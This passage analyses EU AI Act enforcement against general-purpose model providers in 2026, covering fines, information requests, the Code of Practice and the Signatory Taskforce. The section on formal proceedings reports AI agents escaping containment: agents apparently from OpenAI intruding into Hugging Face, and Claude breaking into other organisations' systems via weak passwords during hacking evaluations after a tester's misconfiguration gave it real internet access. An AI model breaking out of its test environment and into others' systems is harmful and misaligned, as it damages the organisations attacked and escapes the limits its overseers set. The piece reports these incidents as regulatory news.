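Article 101 provides for fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while one with €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. Companies can be fined for breaching the Act, as well as for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

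Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This is doubtful for a model that has never left the laboratory, because the Act exempts development.

The AI Office doesn't seem to be able to make unannounced visits when it checks models either. According to Mondaq, it may inspect premises and interview people when it investigates an AI system under its supervision, such as a chatbot that a developer has built on its own model. To check the model itself, it relies on documents, tests and reports from other people. It has therefore set up a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

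### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and Wright gives the same date. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, a Saturday, which is probably the day the news got out, or a mistake. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday briefing on 1 September, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

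The requests concerned either safety or copyright. The safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission hasn't publicly named. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Only 22 companies, including xAI, have signed any part of the Code, so at least nine recipients of the copyright requests haven't signed any of it.

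According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the AI Office's safety questions to the largest companies covered what protections they had in place, how they had used external experts to test their models, and how they monitored models already on the market. Mondaq reports that the security questions covered protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, which roughly match the attackers in the Code's Security Goal. The companies replied, and the AI Office was still analysing their answers in November.

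Virkkunen called testing by external experts an obligation under the AI Act. For signatories, the obligation comes from the Code. But a company that hasn't signed could say that its own staff did the testing, and the AI Office would have to argue that internal testing wasn't enough.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request about AI systems, though it risks a fine if it gives a wrong answer. But for model providers, Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request under Article 91.

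Mätzler describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. By Mätzler's account, the office now expects companies to have worked out whether they have a model with systemic risk, written their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. If this is accurate, the AI Office is already using the Code to judge companies that refused to sign it.

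### From questions to formal proceedings

The next steps concerned AI agents that had escaped over the summer. Besides the intrusion into Hugging Face, there were three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude broke into other organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had given Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation. Claude got in by fairly simple means, such as weak passwords. Under the Code, more models go to outside testers, often in versions with few safeguards, so the testers' security matters a great deal.

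On 9 October, Virkkunen convened the scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio. Punto Informatico reports that she referred to incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. A week later, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. At that stage, the investigation seems to have consisted of asking questions.

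On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. According to KultureGeek, the Office also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, and received their replies on 24 November.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources who say the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January 2027. The same sources say the Commission asked about the incidents in October, not November. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By early December, the Commission had announced no model evaluations, corrective measures or fines.

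Even if the Act covers unreleased models, timing would be an obstacle to fining OpenAI for the intrusion itself. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the provision on fines has applied only since 2 August. The company's duties were already in force, but its lawyers would surely argue that it can't be fined for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a weakness in OpenAI's risk assessment continued after 2 August.

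### The Signatory Taskforce

Alongside the formal requests, the AI Office meets companies in the Signatory Taskforce, which had met four times by July 2026.

The Taskforce is a discussion forum and can't change the Code or decide whether a company complies with the Act. The AI Office's advice there is still likely to influence signatories, because the same office later reads their Model Reports. A company that follows this advice can reasonably expect the AI Office not to treat the result as a breach, though the Commission could change its mind and a court could disagree with both.

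This gives the companies an influence that their critics don't have over how the AI Office interprets the Code. The arrangement is defensible as long as the AI Office publishes what it has told them, as it did after the July meeting. Without such reports, a company outside the Taskforce could be judged by an interpretation it had never heard of.

### What difference a signature makes

| Matter | Signatory | Company that hasn't signed |
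|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office checks | Whether the company follows the Code | Whether the company's own method meets Article 55 |
| Documents the AI Office receives | Framework and Model Reports by fixed dates | Mainly what it asks for |
| Testing by outsiders | Compulsory before release, with two exceptions | The company must show that its testing is adequate |
| Serious incidents | Initial report within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" |
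| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |
| Setting the fine | The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account | No such commitments to consider |
| Signatory Taskforce | Takes part | Doesn't take part as a member |

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission warns that companies that don't follow the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about them. These requests would mean more work for them than for signatories, which can answer many questions by pointing to a document they have already sent.

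So far, though, signing hasn't protected companies from enforcement. The two that reportedly face formal proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, have both signed the whole Code. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents involving Meta's agents, but there are no reports of planned proceedings against Meta, which refused to sign. The difference probably reflects how serious the known incidents are more than any preference for non-signatories.

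Signing the Code can also widen what the Commission asks a company about. In April 2026 it was discussing Anthropic's cybersecurity models with the company, although they weren't available in the EU. *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (Landauro, 2026) quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said Anthropic's commitment to the Code requires it to assess and limit risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". The Commission would find it harder to put those questions to a company bound only by the Act, whose duties depend on placing a model on the EU market. However, a company that answers such questions early has less to fear when it releases the model.

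### How hard the AI Office should push

The best argument for using the powers early is that the Code's vague terms will mean little until somebody applies them. Companies will keep reading "appropriate" in their own favour, and each new Framework will make the lenient reading look more normal. The incidents of 2026 also showed that the AI Office can't rely on companies to tell it everything.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it supported California's law, saying the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety commitments as competition intensified. Two months later, it publicly dropped its own pledge to pause. If even a company that takes safety seriously revises its promises under competitive pressure, regulators may not be able to rely on voluntary restraint.

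Companies tend to stress flexibility and the benefits of fast deployment. OpenAI wants rules that are "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" and that can adapt as the technology changes. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google called prompt and widespread deployment important and hoped the Code would give Europeans access to first-rate AI tools. Anthropic also supported the Code in 2025, provided the EU implemented it thoughtfully. These concerns are reasonable, because a company that fears a fine for every imperfect test may release its best models in Europe late or not at all. European hospitals and software companies would then lack tools that their attackers might still obtain.

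This is a reason to be careful with fines and recalls, but a much weaker reason not to ask questions. Answering a request takes staff time and may reveal secrets to the regulator, but it doesn't keep a model off the market. Evaluations are a bigger burden on both sides, so the AI Office could reserve them for cases where the answers are poor or the model is unusually dangerous.

Martino Lena's objection, that the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms the companies partly define, applies to both early and late enforcement. Requests for information are probably the best available response. The AI Office can ask every developer the same question, such as how many hours it spent eliciting a model's hacking abilities, or which score would have put the model in a higher tier. The answers would make the companies' tiers easier to compare, and a company whose definition was far more lenient than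 the others' would have to explain why. The AI Office would still be judging companies partly against one another, so this would work badly if they were all too lenient.

The American government's objection is political. According to Bloomberg, President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and formal proceedings could increase tensions with Washington. Most leading developers are American, so even a neutral regulator would mainly investigate American companies. Virkkunen pointed out that several American states were also investigating. The Commission could strengthen its claim to neutrality by asking every developer with similar incidents the same questions about escaped agents, regardless of its home country or whether it has signed the Code.
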